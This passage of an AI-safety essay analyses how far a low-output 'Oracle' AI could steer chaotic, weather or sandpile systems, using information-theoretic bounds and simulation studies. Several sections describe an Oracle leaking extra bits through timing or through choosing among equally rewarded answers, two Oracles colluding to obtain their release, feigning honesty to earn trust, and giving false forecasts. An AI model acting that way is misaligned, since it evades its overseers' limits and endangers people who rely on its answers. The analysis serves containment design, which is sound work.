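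An Oracle can send fewer bits when somebody else stabilises the system, because the theorem applies to the total information that reaches the system's controls, whoever provides it. Suppose engineers have their own sensors and an automatic controller that can hold a machine on either of two orbits. An Oracle can then select the orbit with one bit and leave the thousands of corrections to the controller. People who act on an Oracle's answer can therefore supply information as well as force.

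### Systems that hold themselves in place

The data-rate theorem gives the bit rate needed to hold a system at a point, but a controller may only need to keep it within a larger region. At r = 3.9, the logistic map sends every x between 0 and 1 to a value between 0 and 1, so x stays in that range without any messages from the controller. The motion inside the range is still chaotic, and holding x at the fixed point would take 0.93 bits per step.

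Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, gave a general version of this. For a well-studied class of chaotic sets, he proved that the rate needed to keep a system inside the set is at least

total instability − the part of the instability that does not lead out of the set.

The first term is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents. The second is an entropy that measures how much of the chaotic motion stays within the set. If nearby states gradually leave the set, the difference is positive, and Kawan relates it to the rate at which they escape. If the set contains an attractor, the two terms can be equal, which reduces the required rate to zero. Kawan proved that, under further technical conditions, his bound is exact in two extreme cases, when the set contains an attractor and when the controller has to cancel all of the instability. He left the cases in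 between open.

A controller can send messages and still have a rate of zero, because Kawan's rate is an average over unlimited time and a fixed number of bits at the beginning doesn't change it. The controller may need several messages to bring the system into the attractor, after which the system stays there by itself. For a narrow-output AI, those first few bits may be all that matter. Limiting the rate of communication therefore makes continued steering difficult but doesn't rule out one lasting change.

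Noise makes staying in place more expensive, at least for a controller that cares about precision. The data-rate theorem gives a rate of zero for holding a particle at the bottom of a valley, because the particle rolls back there unaided. In practice, random disturbances keep moving it about, and a controller that wants to hold it closer to the bottom than the valley's own shape does must keep correcting it. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, proved that

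information rate ≥ passive entropy rate.

The passive entropy rate is the rate at which the system's entropy would begin to rise if the controller stopped. To keep the system's statistics constant, the controller must remove entropy as fast as the system's own motion adds it, and it can do so only by using information about the system's state.

Their simplest example is a switch that flips at random between 0 and 1, at an average rate γ, while a controller tries to keep it at 0. If ρ is the share of time that it spends at 0, the controller needs at least

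(2ρ − 1) γ ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)) / ln 2 bits per unit of time.

If the switch flips once a day on average, keeping it at 0 for 70 per cent of the time takes about 0.5 bits a day. Keeping it there for 90 per cent of the time takes 2.5 bits, and 99 per cent takes 6.5. A daily yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so it could at best keep the switch at 0 for somewhere between 70 and 90 per cent of the time. The two higher targets take more than one bit per flip because the controller has to act soon after each flip, so it also needs information about when to act.

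Partial control also takes little information. Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that bacteria swimming toward food use only about a hundredth of a bit per second, which is enough to give their wandering a useful direction but not to keep them on a straight course. Someone who wants to make a noisy system more disordered may need no information about its state. In that case the passive entropy rate can be negative, and Leighton and colleagues give an example in which the best controller uses no feedback. Their bound covers only systems that a controller maintains in a steady condition. They leave moving a system from one state to another in a limited time to future work, so the bound does not restrict a single push.

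### The limit for a single message

An Oracle that gives one answer and then stops cannot hold an unstable system steady, but it might still bring about a particular event. A simple limit on its ability to do so applies to any system, however intelligent the AI is.

Suppose the AI can send n bits, so it chooses one of 2ⁿ messages, and it wants some outcome T. For each message m, let pₘ be the chance of T if the AI always sent that message, regardless of the circumstances. Then, however the AI chooses,

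P(T) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N, where N = 2ⁿ.

This is because the AI can bring about T only in a situation where at least one of its messages would lead to T. The chance of being in such a situation cannot exceed the sum of the chances that each message would work.

Statisticians use the same reasoning to bound the risk of a misleading result when someone looks at data before deciding how to analyse them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that if each possible analysis, when chosen in advance, has at most a probability β of misleading, then the probability for an analysis chosen after seeing the data is at most β times the number of possible analyses.

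If T has a one-in-a-million chance under every fixed message, an AI that can say only yes or no can raise the chance to at most two in a million. With ten bits, it can raise the chance to at most about one in a thousand. To be certain of T, it needs at least log₂ 1,000,000 bits, or about 20. A combination lock with a million codes meets the limit exactly. Someone who knows the code can send it to a friend in 20 bits, but if they can only tell the friend which of two codes chosen in advance to try, the friend will almost always fail.

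This calculation does not depend on what the AI knows. A perfectly informed AI might know on some rare day that "yes" was certain to lead to T, but the limit means there are at most two days in a million on which either "yes" or "no" would lead to T.

An AI that wants to do harm may accept many different outcomes, in which case the limit applies to the chance that any of them happens. If there are a thousand possible disasters, each with a one-in-a-million chance whichever answer is fixed in advance, the chance of at least one could already be about one in a thousand. A yes-or-no answer could at most double that chance. This limit is less reassuring than the one for a single, particular disaster.

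The protection disappears if some fixed message is already likely to cause disaster. Suppose a control room opens a dam whenever the Oracle says yes, and opening it would flood a town. The chance of a flood under a constant "yes" is then close to 1. The sum is at least that large, so the limit does not prevent the Oracle from causing a flood at any time. A system close to a threshold might be similarly vulnerable, since even an unremarkable answer could set off a cascade.

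Designers can at least use the formula to check what would happen if the Oracle always gave a particular answer, which does not require them to understand the Oracle. If they want the total chance of disaster to stay below one in a thousand and the list has two answers, it is enough for the chance under each fixed answer to be below one in two thousand. With 1,024 answers, that limit falls to just under one in a million, which is a demanding standard and hard to verify for an answer that starts a war or a large research programme.

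The limit also depends on how many different messages the AI could send, rather than the average amount of information it does send. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) gives a similar result for average information, but the guarantee is far weaker, so capping average output is a poor substitute for restricting the AI to a few possible answers. Suppose an AI stays silent on nineteen occasions out of twenty and sends a 20-bit message on the other. Its messages average only about one bit per occasion, but it can open the million-code lock 5 per cent of the time. An AI restricted to yes or no could open it at most 0.0002 per cent of the time.

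### Bits carried by timing

An AI limited to two answers can send more than one bit if it also chooses when to reply. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the choice of minute carries log₂ 1,440, or about 10.5 bits. Adding a yes-or-no answer doubles the number of possible messages to 2,880. If the exact second matters, timing alone carries about 16.4 bits, and a choice of millisecond carries more than 26. Even without a choice of timing, an Oracle that may say yes, say no or decline to answer has three possible messages, or about 1.6 bits.

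The OGY controller relies heavily on choosing when to act. In the earlier example it waited about 500 steps on average, and picking one step out of 500 takes about nine bits. An AI that could give only one answer, but could wait indefinitely for the right situation, would have a similar advantage.

Control engineers met this effect in event-triggered designs, where the sensor sends a message only when the system reaches a certain condition, such as the error exceeding a set size. Some of these designs appeared to break the data-rate theorem. *Time-triggering versus event-triggering control over communication channels* (2017) explains that the theorem still holds because the controller also learns something about the state from when each message arrives. According to *The value of timing information in event-triggered control* (2016), such a controller can stabilise a system with messages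 at any positive bit rate if delays are short enough.

*Stabilizing a linear system using phone calls when time is information* (2018) takes this to its extreme by allowing only one possible message, like a phone that rings but is never answered. The content of each call carries zero bits, so all the information is in the timing. Whether this is enough depends on how unpredictably the calls are delayed. If the delays are exponentially distributed, timing alone cannot stabilise the system when the average delay exceeds 1/(ea), where a is the rate at which errors grow. This threshold is a little over half the time an error takes to double.

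Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti balanced an upright pendulum in a laboratory test while sending fewer bits of message content than the data-rate theorem requires of a controller that ignores timing (*Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, 2019). As they increased the delay, they had to send more content to replace the information that the timing no longer carried.

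Designers can remove most of this channel by releasing every answer at a preset time, so that nobody outside learns when the Oracle finished. If it misses the deadline, its silence is still a possible message, so designers should either add silence to the list or replace it with a default answer. These precautions add little burden and remove ten or more bits.

### Many answers and many Oracles

Bits also add up across answers. A series of k answers, each chosen from a list of N, can form Nᵏ sequences, and the single-message limit then applies to the whole sequence. The table shows the highest chance an outcome can have under this limit if its chance is one in a million under every fixed message or sequence.

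| Output | Possible messages | Bits | Highest chance of the outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One yes-or-no answer at a set time | 2 | 1 | 0.0002% |
| One answer from a list of 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.1% |
| One yes-or-no answer at any minute of a day | 2,880 | 11.5 | 0.3% |
| One yes-or-no answer a day for two weeks | 16,384 | 14 | 1.6% |
| One yes-or-no answer a day for 20 days | 1,048,576 | 20 | No limit |

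The last row shows only that, after 20 days, counting bits no longer rules out an Oracle achieving the outcome. The Oracle would still need the right knowledge, and people would have to respond to its answers in a suitable way.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of how answers that are safe separately can become dangerous in pairs. Designers are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can judge the result only after combining the halves, the two Oracles do best by each supplying half of a dangerous ten-bit message that leads to their release.

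The designers remove the Oracles' motive to cooperate by settling each reward before asking for the next answer. They check the first half, reward the first Oracle, and shut it down before running the second, so the first has nothing to gain from what happens later. The best questions are therefore ones that people can divide into parts and verify separately. This method also leaves an Oracle little freedom if only one answer earns the full reward. If sixteen answers would earn equally high rewards, however, the Oracle can choose among them without losing any reward and use its choice to convey four bits of information for another purpose.

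The condition constrains the Oracle's goals but does not reduce the number of bits that leave the box. If training produces an Oracle that cares about more than its current reward, it could use a long series of answers as one long message. Over many questions, the safety of a low-bandwidth Oracle therefore still depends on its goals.

A stronger claim, argued informally, is that even a yes-or-no Oracle can eventually communicate anything. Any plan or computer program can be written as a string of zeros and ones, so people could obtain it by asking whether the first digit is 1, then the second, and so on. The Oracle would first answer honestly for long enough to earn their trust. Someone who wanted a weapon might deliberately ask for a program this way, even if sensible people would have no reason to, and the restriction to yes or no would only slow them down. A program of 10,000 bytes takes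 80,000 questions, or a little over two years at a hundred a day.

A more plausible danger is that ordinary questions lead step by step to a harmful choice. If each answer halves the remaining options, 20 answers can pick out one of a million plans that people could already carry out. Fixing all the questions in advance would stop the Oracle from influencing what people ask next, but the Oracle could still use one bit per question to influence what they do.

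The bits sent by copies of an Oracle add up in the same way. If each copy may only say yes or no, a thousand copies can send up to a thousand bits by answering different questions, but only one bit if they are identical and all give the same answer to the same question. Limits on the separate copies are also less informative than a limit on the total. Kawan and Delvenne studied how to keep two chaotic systems moving in step and found that one can go without any information if the other receives twice as much. They found no such trade-off for controllable linear systems, each of which needs its own minimum rate. In tasks like synchronizing the chaotic systems, someone who checks only one channel might see no messages on it while the other carries everything the task requires.

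## What the controller must know, and the evidence from weather

To steer a chaotic system, a controller needs enough bits and must also know which ones to send. It has to measure the system's present state, predict what each possible input would do, and act before the prediction goes wrong. A more intelligent AI could build better models and learn more from its measurements, but writers on AI disagree about how much this would help, in a dispute that began with a game of pinball. The atmosphere is a larger test case, because meteorologists have detailed models of it and some have used them to search for small changes that would weaken or redirect storms.

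### The pinball dispute

In *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts considers an idealised pinball machine with three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two is 5 centimetres. The board is flat and frictionless, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

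Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is round, its surface faces slightly different ways at the two points of contact, and the angle between them is at least d/R. Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, which doubles the difference in direction to at least 2d/R. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

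2L × d/R = 5d.

Heninger starts with an uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², to about 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of one might miss it completely. Better equipment cannot extend the forecast much further, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain.

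The calculation also assumes that the player knows exactly where the disks are. If the player's model puts one disk a thousandth of a millimetre from its true position, the first bounce introduces an error of about that size, and six bounces later the error is about 1.6 centimetres. Forecasters call this kind of mistake "model error". Better measurements of the starting state do not remove it, so knowing the ball's position to the width of an atom would be almost useless.

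Heninger argues that the limit on prediction also limits skill, because a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. A superintelligence with better cameras and a more precisely made machine might outperform people after eight bounces, but it could not predict the ball's path beyond the twelfth. He also notes that professional players avoid the chaotic parts of the board. They catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them.

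The writer Gwern Branwen replied that professional players' habits refute the inference. Heninger's calculation describes a ball that nobody touches after launch, so it doesn't show how well someone can play with flippers. Branwen also pointed out that Heninger would have drawn the same conclusion if the calculation had given 120 bounces.

Branwen claims more generally that speed, foresight and force can substitute for one another. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fairly simple controllers can hold it because they react quickly. A slower controller needs better forecasts or stronger inputs. For hurricanes, Branwen suggests disrupting the warm air in which they form, steering them after they form, or changing tax and insurance rules decades in advance so that fewer people live on the coast.

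The reply refutes Heninger's inference, because his limit applies only to a player who cannot keep acting. However, most of the substitutes Branwen describes are unavailable to an AI that answers rarely and in few bits. It is too slow, since a pinball would bounce thousands of times between its daily answers. Any force comes from the people who act on those answers. The AI may have excellent foresight, but using foresight in place of speed requires much more precise knowledge. In Heninger's game, acting one bounce earlier allows a push one-fifth as strong but requires the player to know the ball's position five times as precisely.

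That leaves the choice of where to intervene. "Use the ramp" is very short advice, and a skilled player can carry it out with their own reactions. A change to insurance rules similarly needs only one decision, and its effect over several decades doesn't depend on the path of any particular storm. The part of Branwen's reply that applies to a narrow-output AI is therefore mostly about avoiding chaos, and it gives little support to the idea that such an AI could use chaos to turn a remark into a chosen disaster.

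### Drift and competing controllers

A small nudge is useful only if the controller knows the system's state well enough to predict the result. Suppose a player knows the ball's position to within a hundredth of a millimetre and moves it by a thousandth. Both distances grow fivefold at each bounce. After five bounces, the nudge has moved the ball by about 3 millimetres, but the player's uncertainty about where it would have been without the nudge is about 3 centimetres. The player has changed the ball's path but has little control over where it ends up.

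Even if the ball reaches the intended path, it soon drifts away unless the player keeps correcting it. The laboratory controllers described earlier made such corrections at every cycle.

Other people may be controlling the same system. A rival might want the ball to follow its original path, check it at every bounce and be able to detect displacements larger than a tenth of a millimetre. If the first player moves the ball by a thousandth of a millimetre, the rival misses the change for two bounces, notices it at the third and pushes the ball back. If the first player can act only once every ten bounces, they must wait seven more to respond. The rival doesn't need to know that anybody interfered, just as a thermostat can make up for an open window without detecting the window.

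This makes small nudges least promising where other people get fast feedback and know where they want the system to be. A nudge can still succeed if they are too weak to reverse it, or if it pushes the system past a point of no return before they next check it. Nobody is trying to hold the weather on a particular course, so nobody would cancel a nudge or preserve its effect.

### Hoffman's proposal

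The atmospheric scientist Ross Hoffman proposed in 2002 that people might control the world's weather through a series of small, precisely calculated changes. Forecasters would recalculate the changes as the weather developed, making this a form of feedback control. Hoffman, Grassotti and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Controlling the evolution of a simulated hurricane through optimal perturbations* that the atmosphere's sensitivity suggests this could work if people observe and model it well enough.

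To calculate the changes, Hoffman's team adapted a forecasting technique called 4D-Var. Forecasters normally use it to adjust a model's starting state until the simulation fits several hours of measurements. The team replaced the measurements with a goal, so that the technique would find a small change in the starting state that achieves it. In *Using 4D-Var to Minimize Property Damage in an MM5-Simulated Hurricane*, Hoffman, Henderson and Leidner described this as a crude version of one small part of the global system. The team applied the technique to simulations of two hurricanes from 1992, Iniki and Andrew, over 6 or 12 hours. In an early test, they changed the simulated Iniki's position at the end of six hours.

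Henderson, Grassotti and colleagues weakened a simulated storm in *A 4D-Var study on the potential of weather control*, but the changes they made took a large amount of energy. This may be partly because a small change has little time to grow in a few hours. Allowing more time would let a smaller change work but require a more accurate forecast, the same tradeoff as in pinball.

### Toy models

Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested the idea on a system simple enough to repeat the experiment many times. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the system in 1963 as a much simplified model of moving air. It has three variables, and its path traces two loops that look like a butterfly's wings. The system circles one wing, then switches to the other at irregular intervals. Miyoshi and Sun tried to keep it in one wing.

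One run of the model served as "nature", which the controller could not see directly. Every eight time steps, the controller received measurements with random errors of about 1.4 units. It combined them with three parallel forecasts to estimate the state, with a typical error of 0.32 units. It then ran the forecasts further ahead and did nothing if none of them switched wings. If at least one did, the controller compared a forecast that switched with one that stayed and used the difference to choose the direction of its pushes. It gave nature a small push at each of the next seven steps, then received new measurements and began again.

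Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 tests for each combination of settings. Each test lasted 8,000 steps, enough for about 107 trips around a wing, and counted as a success only if nature stayed in the chosen wing throughout. With forecasts that extended four trips ahead, the success rates were as follows.

| Size of each push (units) | Successful tests |
|---:|---:|
| 0.02 | 5% |
| 0.03 | 97.5% |
| 0.05 | 97.5% |
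| 0.1 | 82.5% |
| 0.3 | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% |

A push of 0.03 units is about 2 per cent of the typical measurement error and 5 per cent of the distance the controlled system moves in one step. Larger pushes were less reliable, partly because a strong push in response to a false alarm could do harm.

Miyoshi and Sun found that pushes in random directions were ineffective, and that control rarely worked when the forecasts covered less than two and a half trips. A switch takes about 2.3 trips to develop, so a controller with a shorter forecast detects it too late for a small push to prevent it.

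Pushes of 0.03 worked even though the controller's estimate was typically wrong by ten times as much. One reason is that the controller only had to keep the system in one half of the attractor, not on an exact path. Another is that the pushes accumulated. When Miyoshi and Sun left out the pushes that had failed to prevent a switch on their own, control with small pushes became much less successful.

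More measurements did not always help. When the controller measured only one particular variable of the three, every test succeeded with pushes between 0.03 and 0.1. In *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024), Yohei Sawada of the University of Tokyo tried a different control method on the same task and suggested a possible explanation for this result. Miyoshi and Sun's method needs some forecasts that stay and some that switch, so it works best when the forecasts differ considerably, and less complete measurements make them differ more.

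The inputs in this experiment had very low amplitude, but the controller decided 1,000 times per test whether to push. Those decisions alone could carry up to 1,000 bits, not counting the directions of the pushes.

Other toy models give similar results under harder conditions. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) finds that, in a version of Lorenz's system with random disturbances of up to 0.080 units, corrections of up to 0.055 are enough to avoid an unwanted outcome. The corrections can be smaller than the disturbances because the controller only has to avoid one region, whereas holding a system on an unstable orbit requires it to cancel each disturbance. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) uses small pushes to prevent extreme events in another of Lorenz's models, with incomplete and inaccurate measurements. *Regime identification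 and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (Liu, Huang and Lall, 2025) adds seasons and noise to a model of the jet stream, and its controller acts only when the system becomes especially unstable or seems likely to enter a dangerous state.

All these models leave out the rest of the world. A city's weather depends on air that arrives from elsewhere, and Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, studied what happens when a controller can act only within a small region. He derived an approximate formula for how long the weather there can stay close to the desired weather:

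T ≈ (1/a) ln[(γ + a)E / (bF)].

Here a is the rate at which differences from the desired weather grow outside the region, and γ is the rate at which the controls shrink them inside. E and F are the initial differences inside and outside, and b measures how strongly conditions outside affect the region. Because of the logarithm, better controls add little time. If the differences outside double every day, controls that work ten times faster add at most about 3.3 days.

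Sawada tested the formula on an equation that produces chaotic patterns across a surface. The whole pattern converged on the target when there were enough controls everywhere and they were strong enough. The same controls, placed only in a square covering 1/256 of the surface, worked briefly before differences from the target flowed in from outside and grew. How long they worked varied widely among 100 pairs of starting conditions, even with identical controls. Control lasted longer when the desired pattern differed from the natural one mainly inside the square. A controller might therefore weaken an isolated rain cloud for a while, but could not choose a city's weather independently of the weather around it.

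### Full weather models

Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, applied Miyoshi and Sun's approach to a realistic weather model. They simulated one idealised cyclone in an area 2,000 kilometres square. A controller with 100 parallel forecasts tried to weaken the cyclone by removing water vapour from the lowest layer of air, which would deprive the storm of some of its heat. Every hour for 72 hours, the controller updated its estimate, forecast the next hour and chose where to remove vapour. The goal was to raise the pressure at the storm's centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals.

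When Sawada and colleagues write that "small-scale perturbations which leverage chaos cannot be robustly found", they are describing earlier "perfect model" experiments. In those, researchers compared a simulation with and without an intervention over a longer period than anyone could forecast, as if the controller knew the future. Sawada and colleagues' own controller had to work from imperfect measurements and short forecasts, and they report that it did find effective small-scale changes.

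Sawada and colleagues do not show that a controller can find such changes reliably. They tried six settings that allowed interventions over progressively smaller areas, and the cyclone weakened in every setting except the one with the smallest area. All six tests used the same storm, and they leave the overall success rate to future work. They also say that they aimed to offer a way of searching for interventions, not to prove that people can control cyclones.

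The controller had two major advantages over anyone trying to control a real storm. The same weather model produced both the storm and the forecasts, so the forecasts had no model error. The controller also received measurements of wind, humidity and temperature from every second grid point in each direction, about three million readings an hour. The wind readings were accurate to 0.1 metres per second.

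The interventions were small only in comparison with earlier proposals. An earlier study concluded that weakening cyclones by cooling the sea surface would require cooling around 100,000 square kilometres and would not be feasible. Sawada and colleagues estimate that intervening over less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time might be enough if the location keeps changing. However, their controller removed about 0.5 grams of water per kilogram of air from a layer roughly 500 metres deep, which amounts to nearly 300,000 tonnes of water over 1,000 square kilometres.

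*Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (Higuchi, Nagai and colleagues, 2025) looked for even more localised interventions. To reduce rainfall, a controller could change the wind in a single cell of a weather model, either once at the start or repeatedly. A search program tried up to 300 possible interventions, running the weather model for each one. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next, generally found the best ones. Such a search is easy in a simulation because the program can start every trial from the same state. To intervene in the real atmosphere, a controller would have to run its trials in an imperfect model, starting from an imperfect estimate of the present weather.

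AI forecasting models make these searches much faster. In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) used one called Aurora to alter simulations of three past events. They identified two or three places where the atmosphere was especially sensitive and changed the heat and moisture there once, several days before the event. A change made seven days before Hurricane Sandy's landfall in 2012 moved the simulated track by about 322 kilometres. Another reduced the most extreme cold of the 2021 Texas freeze by about 10°C. The third reduced the moisture carried by a 2022 atmospheric river, a long band of very moist air, by only about 5 per cent.

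In their toy models, Huang and colleagues needed less than 0.03 per cent of the system's energy in one case and less than 2 per cent most of the time in another. Their changes in Aurora were much more demanding, warming the air by 6.7 to 10.4°C and altering its moisture by 2.3 to 3.4 grams per kilogram. Warming a block of air 10 kilometres square and 1 kilometre deep by 8°C takes about as much energy as a one-gigawatt power station produces in nine days. Cloud seeding could supply some of this energy by releasing heat stored in water vapour, but only where conditions are suitable.

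The atmosphere may not respond as an AI model predicts. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) studied this using GenCast, another AI forecasting model, and all 219 events from 2022 that met its definition of extreme rainfall. It first applied a method designed to fool forecasting models, which reduced the forecast rain in the target areas by 95 per cent. The method had exploited a weakness in the model and had not found a way to control rain, because in some cases the rain disappeared without any increase nearby, which is physically unrealistic.

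Ueyama and colleagues then developed a method that keeps the changed weather closer to patterns the model has learned from real data. A gentle version reduced rainfall in the target areas by 31 per cent on average and brought 78 per cent of the extreme locations below the threshold. A stronger version reduced rainfall by 80 per cent and brought all the extreme locations below the threshold. In the examples they examined, much of the rain moved to neighbouring areas. The same changes also reduced rainfall in a second AI model for cases in India and Brazil, but only partly for one in Japan. Ueyama and colleagues have not tested the changes in a physics-based model, and they warn that the changes might quickly die away in one.

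### The real atmosphere

Field experiments provide much weaker evidence of control. In September 1961, an American aircraft released eight canisters of silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther, and another aircraft then recorded a fall in the energy of the winds. The United States continued such tests for about two decades as Project Stormfury but, as Sawada and colleagues recount, never confirmed that seeding reliably affected the strength of storms.

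Cloud seeding can work on a smaller scale. Huang and colleagues credit a 2017 field campaign with the first unambiguous evidence of every stage from the release of silver iodide to snow on the ground. Better measurements may help operators choose when to seed. *A Real-Time Remote-Sensing-Guided Decision-Support Framework for Cloud-Seeding Operations* (2026) describes a field demonstration that used a weather satellite and radar to guide that choice. But making a suitable cloud produce more snow does not require exploiting chaos, and none of these field tests shows that people can steer a large storm with a small, carefully chosen push.

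If small inputs can ever steer the weather, the number of bits needed to specify them may not be the main obstacle. The simpler of Higuchi and colleagues' two simulations had 3,880 cells in which a controller could change the wind. If the strength of the change is a whole number from −30 to 30, specifying one intervention takes about 18 bits. In the cyclone experiment, specifying one grid cell within the permitted 500 kilometres of the storm's centre takes about 15 bits, so a new choice every hour for 72 hours takes roughly 1,080 bits. The best location moved gradually around the storm, so a good code could use fewer bits.

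These bits would be useless without equipment that could change the wind or remove the water at the places specified in the message. But if a government had aircraft ready to seed clouds at sites already chosen with a forecasting model, and asked an Oracle whether to send them, a one-bit answer might have a very large effect, as in the dam example, perhaps moving a hurricane's landfall by hundreds of kilometres.

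Without such equipment, an Oracle could affect the weather only through accidental disturbances, like the boxed AI in the earlier story. Choosing the result would require measurements and a model far beyond anything in these studies. Even with perfect foresight, an AI sending a single message would face the limit described earlier. If a city has a one-in-500 chance of a hurricane in a given week whichever answer the AI gives, choosing between yes and no can raise the chance to at most one in 250.

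A false forecast would be a much easier way to cause harm than steering a storm. If officials ask whether a hurricane will reach their city and rely on the answer, a wrong "no" could leave thousands of people in its path.

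## How small inputs trigger cascades in critical systems

The weather experiments needed good forecasts because a small push to a chaotic system only redirects motion that was going to happen anyway, and its effect takes time to grow. In a critical system, an input can have a large effect almost at once because it releases stored energy that friction or strength was holding back. For example, the slow movement of continental plates steadily builds up stress in the ground, and earthquakes of very different sizes release it suddenly.

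Dry sand shows how the effect of an input depends on the state of the system. As Dhar explains in *Studying Self-Organized Criticality with Exactly Solved Models*, adding a little sand to a gently sloping pile does almost nothing. If the pile is too steep, the same addition will often set off an avalanche about as large as the pile. At the critical slope in between, it may do nothing, move some of the sand or bring down the whole pile. When sand is poured slowly onto a table, the pile reaches this slope on its own. The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld named this behaviour self-organized criticality in 1987 and proposed a simple model of it.

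### The sandpile model

The model is a square grid in which each site holds between one and four grains. At each step, a new grain lands on a random site. A site with more than four grains topples, sending one grain to each of its four neighbours. If this leaves a neighbour with more than four grains, it topples too. Grains that cross the edge of the grid disappear. The next grain lands only when every site is stable.

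Dhar works through an example on a grid of 16 sites. The site in the second row and third column already holds four grains, and a new one brings it to five.

| Row | Grain added | After one toppling | After three topplings | After four topplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 2 4 3 | 4 2 5 3 | 4 3 1 5 | 4 3 2 1 |
| 2 | 2 3 5 4 | 2 4 1 5 | 2 4 3 1 | 2 4 3 2 |
| 3 | 4 1 2 2 | 4 1 3 2 | 4 1 3 3 | 4 1 3 3 |
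| 4 | 3 1 3 4 | 3 1 3 4 | 3 1 3 4 | 3 1 3 4 |

The first toppling brings two full neighbours to five grains each, and both topple together. Each sends a grain to the top right corner, which rises from three to five and also topples. The avalanche stops after four topplings, with four grains lost over the edge.

On the same grid, the size of the avalanche depends on where the grain lands. The grain would have caused no toppling on ten of the 16 sites, one toppling on three, and the avalanche of four on only the remaining three.

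Large avalanches have to happen in this model. Every grain eventually leaves the grid, and on a wider grid it has to make more moves to reach the edge. The average number of topplings per added grain therefore grows with the size of the grid, even though many grains cause none.

Avalanche sizes roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of an avalanche of size s is proportional to s^−τ. Szczepaniak and Malarz (2026), in *Bak-Tang-Wiesenfeld model for various topologies and ranges of interaction*, dropped 100 million grains on grids of a million sites, using six arrangements of neighbours. They found values of τ between 1.19 and 1.23, averaging about 1.21. At that average, an avalanche that moves exactly 1,000 grains is about 16 times less likely than one that moves exactly 100. But there are ten times as many possible sizes between 1,000 and 10,000 as between 100 and 1,000, so avalanches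 in the larger range are still about 62 per cent as common as those in the smaller one. Avalanches therefore have no typical size, and only the size of the grid limits how large they can get.

When Szczepaniak and Malarz dropped only 100,000 grains, the power law did not appear, because full sites were still too far apart for avalanches to spread between them. A small input can set off a large cascade only after enough load has built up in the system.

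The power law is also only an approximation. In *Sandpile avalanches in two dimensions are finite*, Bou-Rabee (2026) reviews simulations in which no single exponent describes the number of topplings. He also proves that one grain on an infinite grid sets off a finite avalanche with probability one, a question that had been open for about two decades. The average distance such an avalanche reaches is still infinite, as earlier work had shown, because very large avalanches are not rare enough.

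Real sand mostly behaves differently. According to Dhar, a pile of roughly round grains steepens by a couple of degrees, collapses in one big avalanche and starts again, so these avalanches come at nearly regular intervals. Piles of long-grained rice do show self-organized criticality. For someone trying to set off an avalanche in a pile of round grains, the timing matters more than the exact place, and a successful trigger only brings forward a collapse that was coming soon.

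### The branching ratio

The branching ratio is the average number of further events that one event directly causes. Suppose each event in a cascade causes either two more or none. If the chance of two is 45 per cent, the branching ratio is 0.9, and the average cascade contains 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 events. The table shows what happens as the chance rises.

| Chance of two further events | Branching ratio | Average number of events | Chance of reaching 10,000 events |
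|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 45% | 0.9 | 10 | Practically zero |
| 50% | 1.0 | Infinite | 0.8% |
| 55% | 1.1 | Infinite | 18% |

If each event triggers fewer than one further event on average, every cascade dies out and very large ones hardly ever happen. If the average is above one, some cascades continue until they run out of things to topple. In a critical system, the average is exactly one. For example, if each event is equally likely to trigger two more events or none, half of all cascades end with the first event and only about 8 per cent reach 100 events, but the rare large ones are so large that the average cascade size is infinite.

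Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, derive the ratio for a sandpile on a random network. Each node has three neighbours, can hold two grains, and topples when it receives a third. A grain disappears on its way between nodes with probability ε. When a neighbour's grain makes a node topple, that neighbour has already toppled, which leaves two others that might topple next. The branching ratio is therefore

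2(1 − ε)φ,

where φ is the chance that a full node's neighbour is also full. If few grains disappear, the network is critical when φ is about one half.

Losses inside the system keep the ratio below one. *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008), a textbook, states that self-organized criticality breaks down if there is any chance of losing sand away from the edges. A system with small losses can still produce large cascades, but beyond a certain size they become very unlikely. Researchers therefore have to measure whether each real system is critical, and a few catastrophes of different sizes are not enough to show that one is.

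### What it takes to choose an avalanche

If an AI knows how many grains are on every site, it can compute exactly what one more grain will do by applying the toppling rule until the grid is stable. Dhar proved that the result doesn't depend on the order in which unstable sites topple. On a grid of a million sites, the AI can then specify the site it wants with about 20 bits.

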